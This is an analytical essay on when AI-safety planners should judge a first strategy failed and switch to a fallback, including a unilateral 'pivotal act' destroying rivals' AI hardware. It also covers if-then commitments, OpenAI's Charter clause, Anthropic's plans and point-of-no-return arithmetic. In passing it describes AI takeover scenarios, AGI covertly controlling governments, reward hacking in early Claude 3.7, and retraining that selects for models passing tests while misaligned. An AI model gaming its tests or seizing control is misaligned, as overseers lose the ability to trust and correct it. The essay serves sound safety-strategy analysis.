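# When to Judge That an AI Safety Plan Has Failed: Triggers, Late Evidence and Fallback Plans

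## A first plan, a fallback, and the question of when to switch

Many strategies for avoiding a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) have two stages. Their supporters prefer one course, such as persuading governments to halt dangerous AI development, and keep a more drastic course in reserve in case the first one fails. They need a rule for switching, so that they can recognize that the first course has failed while the drastic one can still work.

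The problem came up in April 2022 in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch on LessWrong, a web forum where people debate the risks of advanced AI. The post disputes an argument Critch had heard from dozens of people about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that humans do. People who make this argument believe that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers take extreme care. If one group builds a safe AGI while other projects keep running, they reason, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe one eventually. They conclude that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

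Critch more or less accepted the premises and rejected the conclusion. A company on its way to AGI, he pointed out, will probably develop other startling capabilities first, and it can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted that such things were possible. Those outsiders can then help to bring in regulation, which spares the company from doing the whole job by force at the last minute. He did think that somebody should be able to pull the plug, and he split that thought into two ideas:

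- **Idea A** (for "Alright"): "Humanity should develop hardware-destroying capabilities" for emergencies, such as an AGI that has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible nation that is developing AGI unsafely. His example was a non-nuclear device that emits an electromagnetic pulse, which would disable electronics without the wider damage of explosives.
- **Idea B** (for "Bad"): "AGI development teams should be the ones planning to build" those capabilities.

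He endorsed A and rejected B, partly because a company that merely harbours such an intention frightens its rivals and makes them race harder.

### The proposal to keep both

In the comments, a reader suggested a synthesis. An AGI research group would develop safe AGI and then try to convince the world's governments to carry out the shutdown. It would also have a back-up plan to shut down the world's AI research unilaterally "if AGI research is proliferating without impending shutdown". The reader added that, with current institutions, the government route would take consensus and firm implementation across all the major and medium technology powers. (Idea A has changed a little here. Critch had humanity building an emergency tool, while in the synthesis governments put a general stop to the research.)

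The commenter who answered thought the plan was reasonable but had a large reservation. Once a group adopts it, the outcome depends on "a cost-benefit analysis of when Idea B should be deployed". That analysis could be very aggressive, in which case the plan "could easily boil down to just Idea B".

The commenter also thought that a research group would have to be extraordinarily persuasive to get governments to act on this scale. Its options range from ordinary lobbying, through various kinds of AI-assisted persuasion, to an AGI that takes over the world behind the scenes. Beyond some degree of control over governments, the commenter was not sure that persuasion would be any better than a unilateral shutdown. Demonstrations could also set off an arms race, because the group would have to show something that at least threatened to transform the world. Self-driving cars and protein folding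 had clearly not been enough to make governments listen.

The synthesis can therefore turn into Idea B in two ways. The group may decide to act alone much earlier than it intended, or it may go on "persuading" by means that amount to acting alone. A group that expects extinction if it does nothing, and that could lose its chance to act if a rival catches up, will see delay as very risky. Whether that risk justifies acting at once depends on what the group could learn by waiting.

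The wording of the back-up clause makes matters worse. Read literally, its condition for unilateral action was already met when the reader wrote it, because AGI research was proliferating in 2022 and no government was about to shut it down. "Impending" is also hard to judge as events unfold. A commenter who had doubted in 2022 that demonstrations would move governments returned to Critch's post about a year later and conceded that the world had moved marginally closer to a ban on AI capabilities research, though there was still no ban and none in prospect. A supporter of the synthesis could cite that observation as a reason to keep persuading, or as proof that persuasion had failed.

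In this strategy, persuading governments is the *first plan*, the course that the planners prefer and follow until they judge that it has failed. Unilateral shutdown is the *fallback*, a course with greater drawbacks or risks that they hold in reserve for that case. The clause about proliferating research is the *trigger*, the stated condition for switching from the first plan to the fallback.

People are already working on the first plan. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development can go ahead without the risk of catastrophe. Verification is a key part of the design because the parties would not trust one another.

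The synthesis begins with "safe AGI". Researchers normally call that part of the job *alignment*, meaning getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Some people use the same word for the separate task of choosing good goals for AI. The post *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes "aimability" for the first sense and "goalcraft" for the second. The difference matters for a fallback plan because a system that is aligned in the first sense would shut down rival projects on command, whether or not the command was wise. A group that has solved alignment in this sense has a usable weapon but still has to decide when to use it.

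### What counts as a pivotal act

Critch's title refers to a *pivotal act*, and the unilateral shutdown in the synthesis is a candidate for one. The term comes from MIRI's circle. *Pivotal act*, which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 for the online reference site Arbital, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Researchers at first used "pivotal" for both disasters and successes, but kept finding that they had no precise word for the successes alone. By late 2021 they had narrowed it to good events that decisively settle a win or drastically raise the chance of one.

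The entry labels this a "guarded" definition, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch. The temptation arises in arguments about what research is worth doing. A funder might offer grants for AI safety because advanced AI might wipe out humanity. An applicant would find it much easier to write a paper on robotic trucks and unemployment, and can always build a chain of reasoning to justify it: unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes nations hostile, and hostile nations are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each link may be true, but the paper is one small input among many, and it leaves the danger from AI unchanged.

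For contrast, Arbital describes a thought experiment in which a limited AI scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. One week outside would give them about 190 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, so the scan would not save the world by itself, but it would change what the outcome depends on. The entry makes the same point with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and cards are dealt until an ace turns up. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal.

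*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a later LessWrong post, complains that people had begun to apply the term to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can qualify if the people who cause it also have a way to turn the extra years into lasting safety, such as a second plan that succeeds provided humanity survives for six more years. This is a demanding condition for a fallback. A group that wrecks its rivals' hardware with no plan for the time before they rebuild it has taken the drastic option and gained only a delay. A success for the first plan might not qualify either, since Arbital rates even a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technology as a borderline case.

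In the sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch defines a pivotal act as a "single, large world-changing act" that is enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one, with no mention of a billion years. As a fallback in AI strategy, a pivotal act is a single action large enough to end the danger of anyone building a catastrophic AI. Most people who discuss it imagine an advanced AI carrying it out.

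In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one critic objected that the concept of a pivotal act draws an artificial line between possible actions and nudges people towards heroics. The critic argued that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe mostly by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, even though a heroic team of firefighters might save the plant in some scenarios. A defender of the concept answered that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without some major deliberate event. On this view, people can't use general lessons about complex systems to recognise when a situation is an exception to them.

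The critic and the defender disagree about whether many small improvements can add up to safety, and the answer matters for any two-stage strategy. If the critic is right, there may be no single moment to switch plans, only a long series of adjustments. The synthesis makes sense only if the defender is at least partly right.

### Switching too early and switching too late

Mountaineers face a smaller version of the problem. Their standard answer is to set a turnaround time before leaving for the summit, an hour at which everyone heads down wherever they are. In Alliance for Decision Education's *Everest and Extreme Decision-Making*, the expedition doctor Ken Kamler and his host Annie Duke discuss how this protects climbers from the flawed decisions they make when the top is close and turning back is hardest.

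On Everest in May 1996, the turnaround time was 2 pm. Dave Roos recounts for History that three groups had left their camp on the South Col shortly before midnight on May 9, so by 2 pm the climbers had been going for some fourteen hours. According to ExplorersWeb's *The 1996 Everest Tragedy, 30 Years Later*, the rule would have brought everyone back to the high camp before dark, but many climbers ignored it. They had spent a lot of money and were very near the top. The full storm struck at 5 pm, with winds over 100 km/h, while many of them were still on the summit or just below it. It buried the fixed ropes and wiped out the route back to camp.

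These climbers switched too late. The ascent was their first plan and the descent was their fallback. The *lead time* is the interval between deciding to use a fallback and the fallback taking effect, which here was the hours a climber needed to get from the turning point back to camp. The *point of no return* is the last moment at which starting the fallback can still prevent the harm, and it came one lead time before the route became impassable. A fixed turnaround time also guards against *detection delay*, the time between a plan failing and its owners recognising the failure. The weather began to change shortly after noon, but a party that waited for unmistakable proof would have started down at 5 pm in a whiteout.

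The opposite mistake is to switch too early. Two days before the storm, Ed Viesturs, who was on the mountain with another team, went down from the Lhotse Face because the weather was unsettled and, as he put it, "It just doesn't feel right." On the way he met two of the groups heading up. Their surprise made his party wonder whether it was missing its one good chance at the summit. No one could have known that day whether the weather would hold. If it had, the descent would have been a *false alarm*, a switch to the fallback when the first plan would have succeeded.

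Moving the turnaround time makes one mistake rarer but the other more common. With a noon turnaround, more people would have got down safely, but more would also have turned back when they could have reached the top and returned. To reduce both mistakes at once, climbers need something else, such as a better forecast or a faster way down.

Everest is an easier case than AI safety in several respects. Viesturs could accept a false alarm because he had at least two weeks before the monsoon and meant to try again, whereas a company that has sabotaged its competitors cannot go back to patient diplomacy the following month. Going down a mountain is also the safe option, unlike a unilateral shutdown of the world's AI research. Finally, climbers may ignore a 2 pm deadline, but they can agree on when it has passed, and nobody has an equally clear trigger for judging that diplomacy has failed.

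Participants in the discussion under *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* made that gap explicit. One wanted a consensual agreement on AI and would consider less consensual options "if and only if that fails". Another also preferred international agreements and asked, "How do you know when it's failed?" The second participant suspected that it would probably be too late by the time anyone was sure.

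Anyone who holds a drastic fallback in reserve should be able to say when they would switch to it, and that raises further questions. What observation would count as failure, and how late can the fallback start and still work? If proof tends to come after that point, when is it right to act on weaker evidence? AI companies have published *if-then commitments*, promises to take a specified protective step if an AI system shows a specified capability or behaviour. What did the companies do when those conditions were met? Can a group keep a fallback ready without changing how its rivals behave, or how it behaves itself? Could a unilateral pivotal act, the most drastic fallback, ever meet the conditions set by the answers to these other questions?

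## What it means for a plan to have failed, and how to write that down

Suppose that a group is trying to persuade governments to halt dangerous AI development, and wants to say in advance when it would give up. "When the plan has failed" can mean at least four things:

1. The bad outcome has happened. Someone has built a dangerous AI and it has done its damage.
2. Success has become impossible. No halt that governments could still agree on would prevent the damage.
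3. Success has become unlikely. The chance of a halt in time has dropped below some level, such as one in ten.
4. Continuing has become worse than switching. The group would do better to start its fallback now than to go on persuading.

These can be years apart. Suppose the group starts work in 2027. In 2029 the United States and China break off talks, and the group's estimate of its chances drops from 30% to 8%, so success has become unlikely. In 2031 it learns that rival projects are about to move their hardware out of its reach, which would make the fallback useless, so continuing becomes worse than switching. In 2033 a developer loses control of a dangerous system, which copies itself onto computers around the world. A halt to new development can no longer help, and the damage follows in 2034.

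A trigger tied to the damage itself comes too late, because the fallback exists to prevent that damage. Waiting until success is impossible is hardly better, because by 2033 in the example, destroying the rivals' hardware would not help either. It is also very hard to prove that success is impossible when the plan consists of persuading people. In a comment on *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, one reader asked how anyone knows that they have exhausted the effort to explain the risks within the United States. The reader suggested that the previous administration had been less hostile to a slowdown than the current one, and wondered how much difference clearer evidence of danger would make. An election or a frightening accident can revive a campaign that looked dead, so a group that waits for proof of impossibility may wait until the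 fallback is useless too.

"Success has become unlikely" is more tempting, since a forecaster can put a number on it. But the number leaves out what the group would do instead. Give a negotiated halt a value of 1, a catastrophe a value of 0, and a successful unilateral shutdown a value of 0.6, because it averts the catastrophe but does a lot of harm. If persuasion has a chance *p* of working and the fallback has a chance *q*, then switching is better when 0.6 × *q* is greater than *p*. Say that *p* is 20%. With a fallback that works half the time, the group should switch, because 0.30 is more than 0.20. With a fallback that works a quarter of the time, it should carry on, because 0.15 is less. Persuasion is equally unlikely to work in both cases. (The numbers are invented, and the sum ignores the chance to use the fallback later, which makes carrying on more attractive than it looks here.)

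So a trigger should track the moment when continuing becomes worse than switching. But it shouldn't be written in those words, because that would leave the whole decision to a cost-benefit analysis on the day, by people who may be frightened or keen to act. This was the commenter's worry about the plan to persuade first and shut down later. A group can instead work out ahead of time which observations would make switching the better choice, and write those down.

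### The parts of a trigger

A usable trigger needs six parts:

- an observable, meaning the thing that people will look at
- a threshold, or how much of it is enough
- a judge who decides whether the threshold has been crossed
- an action that follows
- a date by which someone has to check
- a default for when the evidence is unclear

The 2 pm turnaround time on Everest had most of these. The observable was the time of day, the action was to go down, and anyone with a watch could be the judge. It hardly needed a default, which matters far more for a campaign of persuasion because the evidence will be unclear most of the time.

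An event trigger fires when someone sees something bad, such as a developer losing control of an AI system. It can fire too late, because the bad event may be the catastrophe itself. People may also miss the warning signs, and in the meantime a year without a visible incident looks like progress.

A deadline trigger fires when a plan has not succeeded by a set date, for example if no treaty is in force by the end of 2030. Nobody has to spot a warning sign, because a lack of news counts as failure. The typical error is a false alarm, since treaties take a long time and a campaign that would have succeeded in 2031 counts as a failure in 2030. A deadline also does not protect against anything that goes wrong before it.

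Under a presumption trigger, people treat the first plan as failing from the start and keep a protective measure in place until someone demonstrates safety. This guards best against missing a failure, but a false alarm can last forever if nobody can demonstrate safety. And if the standard of proof is weak, people will meet it and then stop looking for signs of failure.

How much harm these errors do depends on the action taken. A company that holds back a product on a false presumption loses money but can still release the product next month. A group that presumes diplomacy has failed and destroys its rivals' hardware has abandoned diplomacy before trying it. Presumption triggers therefore suit measures that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse, while an irreversible fallback needs positive evidence that the plan has failed.

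### If-then commitments

The most developed triggers in AI safety are if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, set out the form. A developer names a dangerous capability, X, and the safeguards, Y, that any model with X would need. It promises to have Y ready for such a model, and to hold back deployment or further development if that takes time. Karnofsky had helped to work out the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. (He also disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that adopted it.)

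In these commitments, the first plan is to keep developing AI with the usual safeguards, and the fallback is to stop until better safeguards, Y, are ready. The first plan fails if a model acquires capability X before Y is ready. Acquiring X is not a failure in itself, so a developer has to track its safeguards as well as its models.

Karnofsky calls X a tripwire capability, and in his main example it is the ability to coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if it would give the novice a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely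 to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the developer cannot do both, it should not deploy or keep the model.

The observable is harder to choose. The direct test would be to give novices the model and some equipment and see how many produce a weapon, but nobody can run that test. Karnofsky lists substitutes. Volunteers could attempt laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. Human experts could play the part of a future AI over a chat service, and researchers could turn the transcripts into automated questions. The cheapest option, and the most common in 2024, is to quiz the model on chemistry and biology.

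A basic quiz can show that a model would not make a good weapons adviser, but a model that passes may still be far from the tripwire. Karnofsky says developers can leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near. They can also prepare "limit evals", which he describes in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) as the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. One example is having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes such a test might still lack the real capability, but developers would have no practical way left to check. In his view, they should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.

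This gives the trigger a default, which is the part people most often leave out. The default may be needed fairly often. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, warned that it was becoming harder to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. He described an experiment with AI research tasks that take human experts about eight hours. Models already did roughly as well on them as the humans had in their first two hours. He expected models to master even tasks this hard soon, and suggested that developers might have to watch other signs, such as how heavily AI researchers use AI in their own work, or reports of incidents.

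Karnofsky also limits where the form applies. If a precaution is quick and cheap, he sees no need for a commitment, because developers can take it as soon as the risk seems plausible. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. His six candidates include help with cyberattacks, far cheaper mass persuasion, and the automation of AI research. He thinks the form suits a few large disasters better than risks that build up through many small incidents. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use it for a persuasion campaign, because campaigns usually fail gradually. There is also no test that scores a government's willingness to sign a treaty the way a laboratory can score a model.

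Another weak point is that, under the voluntary versions, the company decides whether its own model has crossed the line. Karnofsky noted that some companies planned to inform their boards and commission outside audits, and he expected that such commitments would eventually need regulators behind them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one of Anthropic's justifications for rewriting its commitments in February 2026 was that the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. The more drastic the required action, the stronger this incentive becomes. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky wrote that one aim had been to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that this never depended on the promises being ironclad, because embarrassment at falling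 short would be enough. That may be enough for a policy meant to get people hired and projects funded, but it is too weak for a trigger that has to fire on time.

Finally, Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could contain an escape clause releasing a developer if a less careful one was close to building more capable models. This clause is a second trigger that switches off the first, and it needs all the same parts, including a definition of "close" and a rule for who decides. In the original proposal, as Painter described it, a developer that used the clause would carry on but would tell the authorities that the risk had become intolerable and call for the state to intervene. He thought companies still had to work out what would count as doing that.

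### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a different kind of promise in its 2018 Charter. Its first plan was to build AGI itself. But it worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

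This is better than it may look, because OpenAI named a painful action and gave a numerical threshold for taking it. Since the threshold was tied to a forecast, the trigger could fire as much as two years before anyone built AGI, which would leave some time for the two projects to join forces.

It is hard to decide whether the condition holds. OpenAI did not say whose forecast would count. One well-informed person might give a rival a 60% chance while another gives it 20%, and the rival keeps much of the relevant information secret. It is also unclear whether "success" means building AGI or building it safely. Waiting for the outcome would not settle whether the condition had been met, since a 60% forecast is compatible with either result. OpenAI would also have to certify a competitor as value-aligned and safety-conscious, and an executive could sincerely doubt that about every competitor.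 The clause has no review date and no default, so in practice OpenAI keeps competing while people disagree.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever acted on the clause. The nearest thing to it came in November 2023, just after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board approached Amodei about merging the two companies, as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. The idea did not get very far, and nothing in the report suggests that the board had judged Anthropic to be within two years of AGI. By June 2026 the two companies were racing each other to go public, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*.

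It is also doubtful that OpenAI was free to keep the promise. Amodei, who later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, had pushed for the clause, and when Microsoft was about to invest in 2019, keeping it was his top safety demand. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had been given a veto over any such merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled, in a passage from the magazine quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #16*. According to the same passage, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. This is largely Amodei's side of the story, and he now runs a competitor. If it is right, though, Microsoft could have blocked the action even if every other part of the trigger was sound.

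Competition law may be a further obstacle. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the complaint rests on the companies' own public statements. The allegation is unproven, and it concerns a general slowdown rather than the Charter. But it gives a company that promises to stop competing another reason to consult its lawyers before it has to keep that promise.

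In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles that leaves out the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to make sure that they had solved serious problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, read this as the end of the commitment to step aside. But OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in August 2026, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds. The new wording contains no threshold and no commitment to stop competing, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken it.

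### Presuming the worst

In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not know how hard alignment would be. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI.

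In a pessimistic scenario, the company would gather evidence that safety techniques cannot work and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a nearly pessimistic one, it might focus on safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime. It recognised that signs of such a scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot" and concluded that it should "always act under the assumption that we still may be in such a scenario" unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary.

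This is a presumption trigger, which addresses the main weakness of event triggers. Anthropic becomes cautious without having to see anything bad first, and relaxes only after someone produces evidence.

The words "may be" are important, however, because a promise to act as though Anthropic *were* in a pessimistic scenario would have required it to stop developing advanced AI immediately. Acting as though it *may be* in one allows the company to build frontier models, provided that it takes care and keeps looking for trouble. It would sound the alarm and halt progress only after some positive sign that the scenario is pessimistic. So the presumption covers the company's general attitude, while the fallback depends on an event trigger with no stated threshold.

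"Sufficient evidence" has no threshold either. Anthropic pointed out that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until somebody builds very powerful systems. If so, good results on today's models would appear in both kinds of scenario and would do little to rebut the presumption. Anthropic did say that in a pessimistic scenario, the failure of its safety techniques would be a key indicator that the problem is insoluble, but it did not say how much failure that would take.

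### How many failures are enough?

Anthropic came closer to answering that in a later plan, *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). The plan compares alignment to bowling with barriers along the gutters, which bounce a badly aimed ball back towards the pins. Developers train a model and examine it with many largely independent methods, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour and inspections of the model's internal workings. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the later part of the training, change something and try again. They repeat this until the model appears to be well aligned. If they are instead "repeatedly failing in consistent ways", they should change plans and explain as best they can why alignment does not seem tractable.

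Exit conditions like this are rare, and this one uses a good observable, since developers run the tests anyway. The threshold is vague, though, because "repeatedly" could mean three times or thirty. The word "consistent" has a sensible purpose, because the same fault returning after several different repairs suggests a deep cause, while unrelated faults may be ordinary mistakes. But a team that finds a new dangerous behaviour every time it removes one is not succeeding either, and the condition, read literally, could let that team continue indefinitely.

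Anthropic has its own strong reason to limit the number of attempts. Each round of testing and retraining selects slightly for models that can pass the tests, whether or not they are safe. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of every test could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but a handful of rounds could be too many with only two or three tests and some bad luck.

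The danger grows with repeated attempts even without that selection effect. Suppose that training keeps producing misaligned models, and that each has an independent 2% chance of passing all the tests. The chance that at least one has passed is 18% after ten attempts and 64% after fifty. A pass on the fiftieth attempt is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a pass on the first, and a team that has set no limit on attempts will be tempted to accept it.

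The plan rests on the hypothesis that the process is fairly likely to converge "after a reasonably small number of iterations". Before it starts, a team that believes this could write down how many iterations it expects to need and use that number to set a limit. If it expects to need about five and has used fifteen without converging, the hypothesis looks wrong, whatever the pattern of the failures.

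The developers would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Anthropic found signs of reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task without really doing it, in early versions of Claude 3.7, and its adjustments partially fixed the problem. Someone could count that as a successful correction or as a failure that the company accepted. Anthropic's general standard is that a warning sign deserves a response if it leads well-informed experts to think that the model is less well aligned than expected, or that there is a non-negligible chance of severe misalignment. Anthropic adds that these judgements have to take competitors' actions into account. The threshold can therefore rise under competitive pressure, when a fixed threshold would be most useful.

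The action is the least specified part, because "change plans" does not name another plan. A team that reaches this point after months of expensive work will have to invent a fallback while competitors keep going, and it will probably find reasons to try the original plan once more.

### Rewriting the vague trigger

Neither company set a date by which its first plan had to show success, and Karnofsky's form does not call for one. A group that hopes to persuade governments needs a deadline, because otherwise it could keep trying for decades without any single event counting as failure. The clause quoted from the 2022 discussion, "if AGI research is proliferating without impending shutdown", lacks a deadline and nearly all of the other parts. Here is one way to fill them in.

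| Part | Rewritten trigger | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | How many developers have a model that can automate AI research, and whether the United States and China have ratified a binding agreement to limit AI training | Whether a model that passes the tests can really do the research, and whether there are secret projects |
| Threshold | Three or more developers, and no ratified agreement | Why three, and whether an agreement with feeble inspections counts |
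| Judge | Five outside experts with no stake in any AI developer, at least four of whom must agree | Who picks them, and whether they all share the group's outlook |
| Action | The group ends its campaign and begins the shutdown | Whether the shutdown would still work, and whether it would do less harm than it prevents |
| Date | The experts meet every six months, and from the end of 2029 a single developer is enough | Whether 2029 is early enough for the fallback and late enough for diplomacy |
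| Default | If fewer than four agree, the campaign continues until the next meeting | How much risk of acting too late is acceptable in order to avoid a needless shutdown |

Unlike the old condition, the new one was false when the reader proposed the plan, because no developer in 2022 had a model that could automate AI research.

It was fairly easy to replace "proliferating" with a count, but "impending" is harder to define. Suppose the experts meet when three developers have crossed the line, Beijing has ratified the agreement and the US Senate will vote in three weeks. The trigger fires, even though persuasion may be about to succeed. The group could add an exception for scheduled votes, but a government that wanted to stall could then keep scheduling them. The trigger can also miss a real failure. If both governments ratify the agreement and a third country continues its project, the condition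 is never met, however dangerous that project becomes.

No wording will remove cases like these, so the experts need some discretion, but discretion brings back the cost-benefit analysis that the trigger was supposed to keep under control. One remedy is to let the experts call off a shutdown whose conditions have been met, if they think continuing is still better than switching, but never let them order one early. They could not then use an aggressive analysis to turn the plan into a unilateral shutdown from the start. However, cautious experts might keep using their veto until the fallback no longer works.

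## The last moment at which a fallback still works

Experts who can postpone a shutdown need to know how long they can afford to postpone it.

Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), argued that people who talk about an AI takeover usually have the wrong date in mind. They picture AIs in firm political control, ordering humans about and holding a monopoly on violence. For someone making plans, the date that matters is when the people trying to reduce the danger can no longer reduce it much. He called this the point of no return, and thought it might come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AGI. (He was thinking partly of careers. Someone who spends years on training before starting to work on AI risk may finish after the last chance to help.)

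He gave three examples:

- A developer has built a superhuman AGI and keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Their AGI may need years to conquer the world, but the only thing left to oppose it with is another unaligned AGI.
- Weaker AIs have spread through the economy. They improve much faster than safety techniques do, and they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.
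- AI is still unimpressive at everything except persuasion. Persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, and the people who used to worry about it may have fallen out or lost their judgement too.

A rich AI industry could block a treaty, but some technical means of shutdown might still be available. Damaged judgement is worse for a two-stage strategy because it affects the campaign, the fallback and the panel that has to choose between them.

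### Is there really a single date?

In the comments on LessWrong, one critic objected to treating the point of no return as an event in the world. Suppose someone wants to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground. When it becomes too late depends on how they plan to stop it. If they plan to use a net, it is too late once the ball is moving too fast for the net to hold, so a stronger net would give them more time.

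The critic also expected humanity to lose influence over AI gradually, in so many ways that nobody could identify one event where everything went wrong. In the critic's view, humanity lost a little when OpenAI launched, a little in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment, and a little when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Another reader suggested that if AI cannot be aligned at all, the point of no return was 1837, and Charles Babbage should have kept quiet about his computing machine.

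Kokotajlo had already acknowledged in the essay that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years ago. He replied that he meant the loss of whatever influence people have now, so the date comes when most of it is gone. This definition rules out 1837 but doesn't provide a way to find the date.

The critic's objection is strongest against a single date for all efforts to reduce AI risk. A planner can accept it and ask about one specific fallback at a time. For example, the planner can ask how late a particular group could start a particular shutdown with the people and equipment it has. That question can be answered, even if the answer is uncertain. A group with several possible fallbacks will have several dates, and should stop counting on each fallback as its date passes. The group also has to be realistic about what it can do. A third commenter pointed out that if anything physically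 possible counts, there is never a point of no return, because somebody could always type out the code for a friendly AI.

Even a single fallback may become gradually less likely to work instead of expiring all at once. In the earlier example with invented values, a successful shutdown was worth 0.6 of a negotiated halt and persuasion had a 20% chance of working. Switching from persuasion to a shutdown therefore made sense only if the shutdown had better than a one-in-three chance. Suppose the shutdown's chance is 60% today and falls by two percentage points a month as rivals spread out their hardware. After a little over 13 months it drops below one in three, and switching is no longer worth it. No dramatic event marks that date, and it would move if the prospects for persuasion changed, but the group can still plan around it.

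### Counting back from the deadline

When a fallback does have a deadline, the arithmetic is short. Let E be the time by which the fallback must have taken effect, and let S be its lead time. The point of no return is

E − S.

Now suppose that the first plan fails at time F, and that its owners recognise this after a detection delay of D. They can still respond if

F + D ≤ E − S.

Nobody knows E in advance, so a planner has to work with a range. Suppose E, the time by which the fallback must have taken effect, is equally likely to fall at any point between 12 and 36 months from now, and the fallback takes 9 months to work. A group that starts at month 15 finishes at month 24, halfway through the range, so it has a 50% chance of being in time. To have a 90% chance, it must finish within the first tenth of the range, or 2.4 months, so it must finish by month 14.4 and start by month 5.4.

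If a planner subtracts the lead time from the middle of the range, the group starts its fallback in month 15 and has no better than even odds. A cautious group has to start more than nine months earlier.

Detection delay uses up the same time. If persuasion fails at month 4 and the group starts its fallback that day, it has a 96% chance of being in time. If the group takes six months to recognise the failure, the chance falls to 71%. D depends on how soon a failure leaves visible evidence, but the group's meeting schedule adds to it. The panel in the rewritten trigger meets every six months. If it meets today, a fallback started at its second meeting, at month 6, has slightly less than a 90% chance of being in time, and one started at its third, at month 12, has a 62.5% chance.

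An uncertain lead time makes the safe date earlier still. If the shutdown is equally likely to take 6 months or 12, the average is still 9, and a start at month 15 still gives a 50% chance of success. But for 90% confidence, the group has to start by month 4.8, because near the beginning of the range a slow shutdown lowers the chance of success more than a fast one raises it.

### How engineers keep a backup within reach

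Engineers face a similar problem when they want to use a controller that they can't fully check. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a solution called the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that performs very well with a simple one that performs adequately and that engineers have verified thoroughly. A small amount of switching logic selects which one is in control.

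Suppose a cart balances an upright pole by rolling back and forth, with a complex controller normally in charge and a simple controller as the fallback. The simple controller can bring the pole upright again if it leans only a little, but if it leans too far or is falling too fast, the cart will run out of track or motor power. Before anyone uses the system, engineers work out the recovery region, which is the set of combinations of position, speed and lean that the simple controller can recover from. They do this using a mathematical quantity, rather like energy, that the simple controller always reduces. Many times a second, the switching logic checks whether the complex controller is about to take the cart out of the recovery region. If it is, the simple controller takes over while it can still recover.

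Sha's example from aviation was the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747, which pilots had relied on for decades. The normal software must keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

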